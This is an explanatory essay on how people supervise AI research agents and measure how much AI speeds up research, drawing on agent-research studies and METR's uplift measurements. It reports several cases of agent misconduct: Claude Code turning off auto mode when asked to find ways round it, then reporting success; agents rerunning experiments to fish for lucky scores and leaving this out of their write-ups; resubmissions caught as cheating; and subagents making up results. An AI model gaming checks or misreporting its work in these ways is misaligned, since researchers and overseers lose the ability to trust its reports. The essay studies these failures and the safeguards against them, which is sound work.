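An instruction file can stop an agent from hiding an error, but a researcher with ten agents also has to decide which of their results to believe. In June 2026 a safety researcher posted an agenda on LessWrong for what they called human-guided agentic research, the study of how people can follow and steer work that agents do on their own. The researcher imagines working in a frontier lab a year or two from now and asks exactly what one would type to brief a swarm of agents that will work alone for a week. "Solve AI alignment" is too vague. Whatever the request, somebody must later find out which paths the agents explored, which they skipped, and whether the success they report is real.

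The author struggled to supervise even a handful of agents. One of them, Claude Code, was looking for ways to subvert auto mode, a setting that lets it act without asking permission each time. When it reported a success, the author asked it to refine the attack. A few turns later the author became suspicious, searched the conversation, and found that Claude had simply turned auto mode off. The author had missed the evidence among everything else Claude wrote. The author also tends to accept one of the next steps an agent offers instead of typing a different one, and thinks putting the free-text box above the agent's suggestions might help.

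### Destinations and directions

In the agenda's terms, "destination-focused" research has an end state that somebody can check. An example is lowering a model's sycophancy score without making it worse at maths. "Direction-focused" research starts from an odd result or a hunch and may lead anywhere, as when a researcher tries to find out why the model flatters only the writers of bad essays. Many projects alternate between the two, because the researcher explores several branches and then pursues one to a definite result.

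When a task has a defined goal, a test can show whether the agents have reached it, and often how close they are. Exploratory work has no comparable test to warn the researcher that it is going wrong. The best approach may even make results worse for a while, so a score that rewards steady progress can steer agents away from it. The researcher also has to compare the branches of the work and decide which to abandon, and an unnoticed mistake near the start of a branch invalidates everything after it.

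Suppose one experiment leads to three follow-ups, each of those leads to three more, and so on for four rounds, for a total of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 experiments. If each has a 10% chance of a serious error, and an error invalidates every result that depends on it, about 28 of the 40 results should be sound on average. A researcher who has time to check and correct four experiments should choose the first four, which raises the expected number to 34. Checking four from the last round would add only 0.3. If each check takes 2.2 hours, as Bai and colleagues' experts needed per project, four checks take about nine hours and all 40 take more than two working weeks.

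The author expects AI companies' work on making models more capable to consist mostly of tasks with a checkable end state, and safety research to gain most from exploration. If so, agents will speed up capabilities work more than safety research. Demski had the same worry in 2024, but the agenda adds a reason for it. How much of each field consists of such tasks is a guess, and some safety problems clearly have a checkable end state.

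### What agents do without redirection

The most practical advice came from a commenter who runs agents on interpretability projects. The commenter's biggest problem by far was that agents fall back on the field's standard techniques, which are common in their training data, even after the project has developed its own. Written documentation helps, but the commenter's impression is that agents still have to be sent back to it roughly 25% of the time.

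The commenter's agents also scale up experiments as soon as they can. Their reasons often sound sensible, but a larger experiment adds little if nobody understands the small one yet, and in original research a sound foundation is often more valuable than a finished result. The agents also quickly turn a single finding into a general rule, which then shapes later experiments or closes off a productive line of work. Some of these rules are right, but more often they come from outdated expectations, and sometimes from a bug.

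Telling the agents to report only the data, without interpretation, helped "tremendously" with the last two problems. The agent that called a circuit's score of −4.2% strong support for its hypothesis would have reported only the number, which few researchers would have misread. But the agent still chooses which numbers to report, and the researcher now has to do all the interpreting, which is manageable with three agents but much less so with thirty.

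### Whether better models will make the tools obsolete

Another commenter doubted that special tools for guiding agents are worth building, because new models soon overtake them, and gave Coordinal Research as an example. Its founder wanted researchers to type a request such as "Replicate X result from paper Y with tweak Z" and get back a report with a record of everything the agents had done. The company raised $125,000, and the founder stopped work on it in early 2026.

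Much of what the founder built became redundant. Claude Code replaced an early version of the agent software and later gained most of the features of a Coordinal program for running agents side by side. In the final months, the founder worked on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems with automatic scoring. Changes to the software around Claude Sonnet 4 raised its average score from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, using about $30,000 of computing. By the time of the post-mortem, published results for newer models already matched or beat that score.

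But the founder gives many other reasons for the failure, including two splits with cofounders, slow grant decisions, and one person trying to do three jobs. The founder also showed the app to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it. Better models don't obviously solve that problem, which is the one the agenda is about. The RE-Bench result also supports both sides. Good software tripled the score of an unchanged model, so tools matter, but the advantage lasted only months.

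The agenda's author had anticipated part of this objection. The author thinks people would still want to steer agents that had research taste, the trained judgement for picking good questions and dropping bad ones. Researchers approach problems differently, and nobody would hire a person to do research and then leave them unchecked for months. The commenter was unconvinced, and asked why anyone would need a special interface to guide an agent that has good judgement and follows its instructions faithfully. The commenter added that good research often leaves its original goal for something more important. The disagreement depends on whether anyone can tell that an agent has these qualities, and the author would not rely on the agent's own account of its work. For now, the most useful evidence comes from experiments in which people left agents alone and then examined their work.

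### Five agents and a leaderboard

Agents did best on problems with a good way to score results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train the misbehaviour out of a small open model. The agents read a shared survey of the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and posted their results to a shared forum and leaderboard.

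A separate program scored each attempt on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on each of two others has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of 20%. A method with no gain on one of the benchmarks scored zero, so agents couldn't do well by exploiting a single test. The program also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

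Because the agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results. The agent couldn't change the paper afterwards, so it couldn't invent a justification to fit the results. Another model compared the paper with the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark per problem from the agents to test whether the improvements carried over.

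The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and were given up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

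This comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Chen and colleagues make both points, and conclude that people should choose the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine what they find. The low cost makes this attractive. At their estimate of roughly $4 an hour in model fees per agent, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than they pay a researcher for seven hours at $150 an hour.

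Sharing results probably helped too. In tests on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they had the forum and 17.1% when they didn't. Removing the literature survey cut the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition ran only once, so the differences might be due to chance.

### A score that agents can flatter

Having a score didn't guarantee success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve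 performance.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 53, and a reader who sees only that run will think the method works. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were.

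Chen and colleagues' agents also resubmitted unchanged methods in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. The hidden benchmark limits the damage, because luck on one set of tests doesn't carry over to another. Anyone supervising several agents can guard against this with little effort by keeping some data out of their reach, asking how many runs each reported number came from, and rerunning the best method with new random seeds.

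The gap between the two studies' results probably also reflects the different tasks they set. Chen and colleagues' agents could adapt methods from the literature, and on sycophancy 98% of their attempts were versions of one published approach. These agents competed against untested ideas submitted by people. Epoch's agents had to find something new and competed against a method that had already beaten a strong baseline.

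Newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly copying the published method without acknowledging it. Agents therefore had trouble carrying out the method even when they knew it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports later tests on Epoch's own work, which includes planning research projects. Neither model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

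### Open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, with no score to optimize. Each paper's original authors graded the agents' answers as they would a conference submission. One paper, which Dumas co-wrote, is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other is about detecting when new data has drifted from the data given to a tabular model. The agents ran Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and GPU credits.

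The agents did all the engineering, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The graders still scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The early ideas were good, and both graders said they resembled their own first approaches. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up when the results were weak. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent dropped all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents asked other models to review their drafts. Those reviews raised many of the problems the human graders later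 identified, but the agents responded by adding caveats and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, produced most of the same failures, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only two papers, that the graders knew they were reading a model's work and had already answered the questions their own way, and that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They add that the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative findings.

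The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results makes sense if agents are poor judges of their own ideas. When a score comes back after half an hour, a bad idea uses up one attempt out of 150, and the leaderboard shows which ideas deserve more work. Without a score, the agent has to decide whether a weak result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small. If it wrongly drops a good idea, nothing later in the project reveals the mistake. The *TASTE* results fit this explanation, since models were little better than chance at choosing between proposals.

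A supervisor would gain more from reading why an agent dropped its first ideas than from reading its final paper. In both main runs, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, so a short review on the first evening could have sent them back to a promising idea with a larger dataset. Finding out what went wrong afterwards is slow. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary for general readers, Kirgis and colleagues report spending more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs.

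Agents that also choose the question seem to produce sound but unexciting work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five such papers, which two other models reviewed. The reviewers' average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Scores from models are weak evidence, but these fit the human graders' complaints.

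The agents' papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were obviously bad. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about work that looks convincing but contains an error that neither people nor agents notice. They argue that this could happen even without sabotage, because important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, and that it would leave people wrongly confident that a model is safe. One LessWrong user hopes to have agents spend a week clarifying the basic concepts of alignment, but doubts that Opus 4.6 is careful enough and fears that such work could confuse the field. That kind of project has no score, and a wrong conclusion might survive for a long time.

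### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Splitting the work among several agents can also make each of them less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The budget covered treatment for only 14 people, so the agents had to sacrifice one goal.

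The teams sacrificed more patients than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between popularity and accuracy, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. So a supervisor can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

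Each team's project manager split the program into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders mostly kept to their own parts and were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data. When they saw it miss sick patients, they often explained the problem away or left it to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated that, across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. A model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts, and the analysis is correlational, so it can't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. The behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news task.

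Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was for the manager both to write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to edit any file. The document seemed to work by making the coders' individual decisions more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the whole program.

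These were software and consulting tasks, and all the agents were Claude models, so the result may not carry over to research. But it is easy to imagine a similar failure there. One agent could prepare the prompts, a second record the activations and a third draw the chart, with each part passing its own checks even though the activations were averaged over padding tokens. A researcher could make one agent responsible for the conclusion, let it change any part of the pipeline, and write down in advance what would make the result invalid. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment offers some support for giving one agent this role. In five cases a subagent made up or misreported a result, and the lead agent, which had been told to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five.

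## How much faster AI makes research: METR's measurements

Researchers who hand work to agents usually feel faster, and some of the guides claim a speedup on that basis. Nanda's impression is that his MATS scholars improved greatly within six months, partly because of better models. BlueDot tells newcomers that setting up an experiment now takes minutes. Neither statement is a measurement. Scholars learn a lot in six months whatever tools they use, a new group may be stronger than the last, and mentors get better at mentoring. No comparison group used the older models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer ones.

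BlueDot's claim covers only one step of the work. Suppose an experiment takes 20 hours from idea to written result, including four hours of set-up. If an assistant cuts the set-up to ten minutes, that step is 24 times faster, but the whole experiment still takes a little over 16 hours, which makes it only 1.24 times faster. The speedup is smaller still if the researcher has to look for mistakes in the assistant's code.

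Most of the careful measurement comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It has tried to estimate speedup and value uplift. Speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI, and it can be much smaller than the speedup.

### Two trials with software developers

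METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to a later note (METR, 2026). That is a speedup of 1/1.19, or 0.84. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

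The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers used models of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation and most of them had little practice with such tools. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup they perceived and the slowdown measured still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. By February 2026 it had concluded that the data were unreliable. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

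The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

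A made-up example shows how much this could distort the result. A developer has ten two-hour tasks. AI cuts the time by a tenth on five of them and by three quarters on the other five. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial measures a speedup of 1.11. Across all ten, the time falls from 20 hours to 11.5, a speedup of 1.74. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks were a minority, which limits the bias, and that its estimate is probably a lower bound. Timing had also become a problem, since people who work on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long either task took.

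Researchers can avoid the refusals by studying work that people have already done with AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working in Claude Code to estimate an upper bound on the speedup. Transcripts can only give an upper bound because people use Claude most for tasks it does well, including some they would otherwise have skipped. They also don't show whether the work was good enough. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems.

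### What 349 technical workers reported

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 87 software engineers. The median answer to a question about speed was that AI made people three times as fast.

METR also asked three questions about value, defined as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. They also estimated what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. On one version of the question, the median respondent put the uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026,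 and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

These answers are hard to check. Someone whose month of work with AI would have taken two months without it should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without AI, but the answers to the two questions differed noticeably. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have unusually strong views about AI. Seven respondents claimed an uplift of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

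METR's own staff reported the smallest gain in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they know about the 2025 trial and corrected for the tendency to overestimate. They may instead have overcorrected, or their work may be harder for AI to help with.

Nobody knows how far to discount the rest. In 2025 the developers thought AI made them 1.2 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.4. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, a reported uplift of 2 would really be 1.4. But the respondents were different people with much better tools, and had been using AI for programming for an average of 19 months, so the same correction may not apply. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also judged the company's survey of its own staff to be weak evidence about risk because of its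 small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### Faster tasks and more valuable work

The threefold speed and the smaller gain in value can both be accurate. People who have AI choose different tasks, and many of the new ones are quick but not very important. METR's example in the survey is a small website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand. A researcher who spends a tenth of the week on it and works as before the rest of the time has a speedup of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website hardly matters. METR staff call such work a "Cadillac task".

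In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) separates three measures using the example of a software engineer. Before AI, a document takes the engineer one hour and a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) takes five. The value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), so the engineer does best by splitting an eight-hour day evenly between the two tasks, which yields 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The even split is still best and now yields 4 of each.

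- **Old tasks.** The old day's work now takes 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours instead of 8, a speedup of 1.67.
- **New tasks.** The new day's work would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.
- **Value.** The value rises from √3.2 to √16, an uplift of 2.24.

If asked how long today's work would have taken without AI, the engineer would truthfully answer three times as long. In general, the value uplift lies between the other two figures if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. If they misjudge how much AI helps, or use it because they enjoy it, the order of the three figures can change.

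### The uplift formula

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied a standard economic model to researchers who use coding agents. The model gives the value uplift *U* as

*U* = [*βg*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

where

- *β* is the share of working time that went on coding before AI;
- *g* is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding;
- *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code can make up for less of everything else, such as reading, thinking and writing.

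At *σ* = 0, coding and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, which Kwa compares to left and right shoes. At high values of *σ*, one can largely replace the other, like butter and margarine. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that researchers divide their time optimally.

Take a researcher who spent 40% of the week coding (*β* = 0.4) and now codes five times as fast (*g* = 5). With fixed proportions,

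*U* = [0.4 × 5^(−1) + 0.6]^(−1) = 1/0.68 = 1.47.

In a 40-hour week, the researcher used to code for 16 hours and do other work for 24. With coding five times faster, the same output takes 3.2 + 24 = 27.2 hours. If the researcher fills the rest of the week with more of both kinds of work, in the old proportions, output rises to 40/27.2 = 1.47 times what it was. However fast coding becomes, the uplift can't exceed 40/24 = 1.67, because the original output still requires 24 hours of other work.

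At *σ* = 1 the exponent 1/(*σ* − 1) is undefined, so *U* is the limit as *σ* approaches 1. When *σ* is close to 1, *g*^(*σ* − 1) is approximately 1 + (*σ* − 1) ln *g*, so the bracket is approximately 1 + *β*(*σ* − 1) ln *g*. Raising that to the power 1/(*σ* − 1) gives, in the limit, e^(*β* ln *g*) = *g*^*β*. For this researcher, *U* = 5^0.4 ≈ 1.90.

The researcher's best use of time changes with *σ* as well:

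| *σ* | Share of time spent coding with AI | Code written, compared with before | Value uplift *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.5 times | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.9 times | 1.65 |
| 1 | 40% | 5 times | 1.90 |
| 2 | 77% | 9.6 times | 2.60 |

A fivefold speedup in coding could mean anything from about 1.5 times to more than 2.5 times as much research. At *σ* = 1, the speedup on the new mix of tasks is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 = 2.6, while the value uplift is 1.9. The survey's medians show a similar gap between the two.

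The figure for *g* has to account for the time a researcher spends checking the agent's code. If checking lowers *g* from 5 to 2.5, the uplift at *σ* = 1 falls from 1.90 to 1.44.

### Eight times as much code

Kwa had no figure for *g* at Anthropic, but he did have one for output. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. The increase in code, *M*, is related to the other quantities by

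*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1)

With *M* = 8 and a value for *σ*, the two equations determine *g* and *U*. Kwa sets *β* to 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. For *σ* = 2, the equations become *U* = 0.5*g* + 0.5 and *g*²/*U* = 8, so *g*² = 4*g* + 4, which gives *g* = 4.8 and *U* = 2.91. For *σ* = 1, *g* is 8 and *U* is 2.83. For *σ* = 0.5, *g* is 23 and *U* is 2.75.

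The uplift barely changes because the two unknowns offset each other. If code substitutes well for other work, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough to produce eight times as much code. If it substitutes badly, they would spend only 17% of their time coding, so the speedup must be very large, and they gain by having far more hours for everything else. The agreement is partly luck, because the effect of small changes in *σ* around 1 vanishes when *M* equals e², about 7.4, which is close to 8.

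The choice of *β*, the coding share, makes much more difference. At *σ* = 1, the uplift is 8^*β*, or 2.3 for *β* = 0.4 and 3.5 for *β* = 0.6. If Anthropic's researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, the uplift would be 2. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about *β* and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

Kwa also thinks AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If important code gets a much smaller speedup, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5.

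This estimate depends on the eightfold figure, but a line of code written by AI may be worth less than one written by a person, because AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers did tasks both with and without access to AI, and their code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with it. Using the middle of that range, 1.83, reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, while AI was writing most of the code throughout.

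Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, or code more than they should because it has become fun. Kwa's examples of the first from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. Nate Rush, a METR colleague, takes these limitations more seriously than Kwa does. Rush guesses that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. The simple version of the formula would then give an uplift of √2.5, or about 1.6. Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks no single metric can settle the matter.

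The figure could also be higher, because Kwa's estimate leaves out any help with work other than coding. If AI makes that work even 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2.

Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress grows with labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. A labour uplift of 2.83 then speeds up progress by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its pace of progress, although the company hasn't published how it reached that view.

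### Inside Anthropic, August to October 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team measured how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models were rising on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

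METR estimated that since October 2025 the models had improved 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that the rate had about doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the 1.77 that follows from Kwa's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since both estimates are very uncertain and they cover different months. But it is evidence that a twofold or threefold uplift for researchers is compatible with the observed progress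 of the company's models.

Readers can't check most of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

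Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR employee Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version of an assessment that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

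These figures describe progress at a company with thousands of processors, internal models and specialists in model training. A MATS scholar can't tell from them how much faster a 12-week project will go.

### People with one model against people with another

The newest measurement is closer to a scholar's situation. It gives everyone the same task, a design METR proposed when the second developer trial failed. In the pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

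The design avoids several of the earlier problems. Participants don't have to work without AI, so they have no reason to refuse, and they can't hold back the tasks they like least. Counting active time also addresses the problem of how to count the hours an agent runs alone.

But the 1.8 compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. The uplift from Fable 5 over no AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 also helps, but the pilot can't show by how much. The 1.8 also measures time to reach a given level, which can differ a lot even when the final results are similar. If most of the improvement to the script comes in the first few hours, a person who gets there in half the time may end the day only slightly ahead. The task also has a clear score, the script's running time, and problems with clear scores are among those on which agents have done best.

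### Alignment and interpretability research

None of these METR studies measures AI's effect on alignment or interpretability research specifically. The trials tested software developers, the survey covered researchers in many kinds of work, and the Anthropic assessment tracked how capable the company's models were. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway. The closest figure for safety researchers may come from METR's own staff, who study the dangers of AI systems and reported the lowest gains in the survey.

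The formula suggests that a single number would hide large differences within the field. Suppose again that AI makes coding five times as fast and that *σ* is 1. An empirical researcher who used to code for 70% of the week would have an uplift of 5^0.7, or 3.1. Someone who does theoretical work like Demski's and codes for 10% of the week would have an uplift of 5^0.1, or 1.2, plus whatever AI adds by discussing ideas. An interpretability researcher with a small model and experiments that finish in minutes is also less likely than an AI company to be waiting for processors, so more of the personal uplift should turn into results.

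The formula also assumes that the extra output is sound. A researcher who produces twice as many findings may do less good than the uplift implies if a quarter of them are wrong but convincing enough for others to build on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about unnoticed errors in automated alignment research, and this concern is partly about the value term, which productivity studies leave out.

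METR's fixed-task design could measure some of this. Participants could use different assistants to investigate an interpretability question whose answer the organisers know, such as which behaviour someone deliberately trained into a model. Experts could then grade the answers, and whether the evidence supports them, without knowing which assistant each person used. Exploratory projects would be much harder to study this way, because graders would have to judge the choice of question as well as the answer. Kirgis and colleagues' study took a great deal of human work for just two questions.

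## What newcomers are told to learn

METR mostly measured people who could already do the work without AI. A beginner also has to decide which parts of the work to learn, and two guides give nearly opposite advice about coding. In September 2025, Nanda put writing and debugging experiments first. BlueDot tells people on a 30-hour research sprint to leave all the coding to a language model. Its undated post recommends Claude Code, so it can't be older than 2025.

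### Skills in order of feedback

Nanda sorts research skills by how long people take to find out whether they did well. Researchers learn within minutes or hours whether their experiment code runs, where the bug is, and what a single result means. They get feedback within days on how well they understand the field's concepts, explore without getting stuck, and write up results. They need weeks to learn whether they chose the right next experiment or gave up on a direction too early. Feedback on having good ideas, the core of research taste, takes months.

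Nanda recommends learning the skills with the fastest feedback first, because they allow far more practice. Someone who writes five experiments a day can write and correct 100 in 20 working days, while someone who needs three months to find out whether a project was a good choice gets four attempts a year. He tells beginners to "cheat" until they develop the slower skills, by taking a question from a mentor or extending a published paper. He warns that novices often become confident in their own ideas long before they can recognise the bad ones.

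The plan built on this ranking starts with at most a month on the basics. Learners code a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and practise techniques such as linear probes and activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones matter. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days, with at least an hour afterwards to review what went wrong. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and continue only those that are going well.

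His rules about AI depend on the stage. In coding tutorials, learners may use a model only in the browser and only as a tutor, and they shouldn't copy its code. With an unfamiliar library, they should try to write the code first and ask when stuck. In research projects, he thinks it is a mistake not to make language models a core part of coding. He preferred Cursor to Claude Code because an editor made it easier to read what the model had written. If an agent's first draft was full of bugs, he suggested reading it or discarding it. If a model wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends reimplementing the experiment by hand when writing up the results.

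Cursor can also run agents, so which of the two products a learner chooses matters less than whether they read the code. Reading the code is at least as important when an agent writes more of it.

### Thirty hours with an agent

BlueDot argues that thirty hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so participants should decide which one they are practising. It recommends research taste, which means choosing experiments, forming hypotheses worth testing, and changing one's mind when the results are surprising. People learn this over many rounds of experiments, and they get through few rounds if they spend hours on code that a model could write in minutes.

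BlueDot also argues that spending less time on code leaves more for writing, which brings feedback and future opportunities, and that nobody will be impressed that a person wrote the code. It considers coding with AI worth practising in itself, because models will always be faster. BlueDot accepts that writing every line oneself is sometimes appropriate, and that researchers have to be sure the code runs the intended experiment. To check this, it recommends asking the same model to summarise the code, then asking it questions until one is confident.

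Nanda's ban on copying code applies to tutorials and BlueDot's advice applies to a short project, so they disagree less than they seem to. They do differ on whether a beginner needs to read the code, and on whether to practise research taste early or late.

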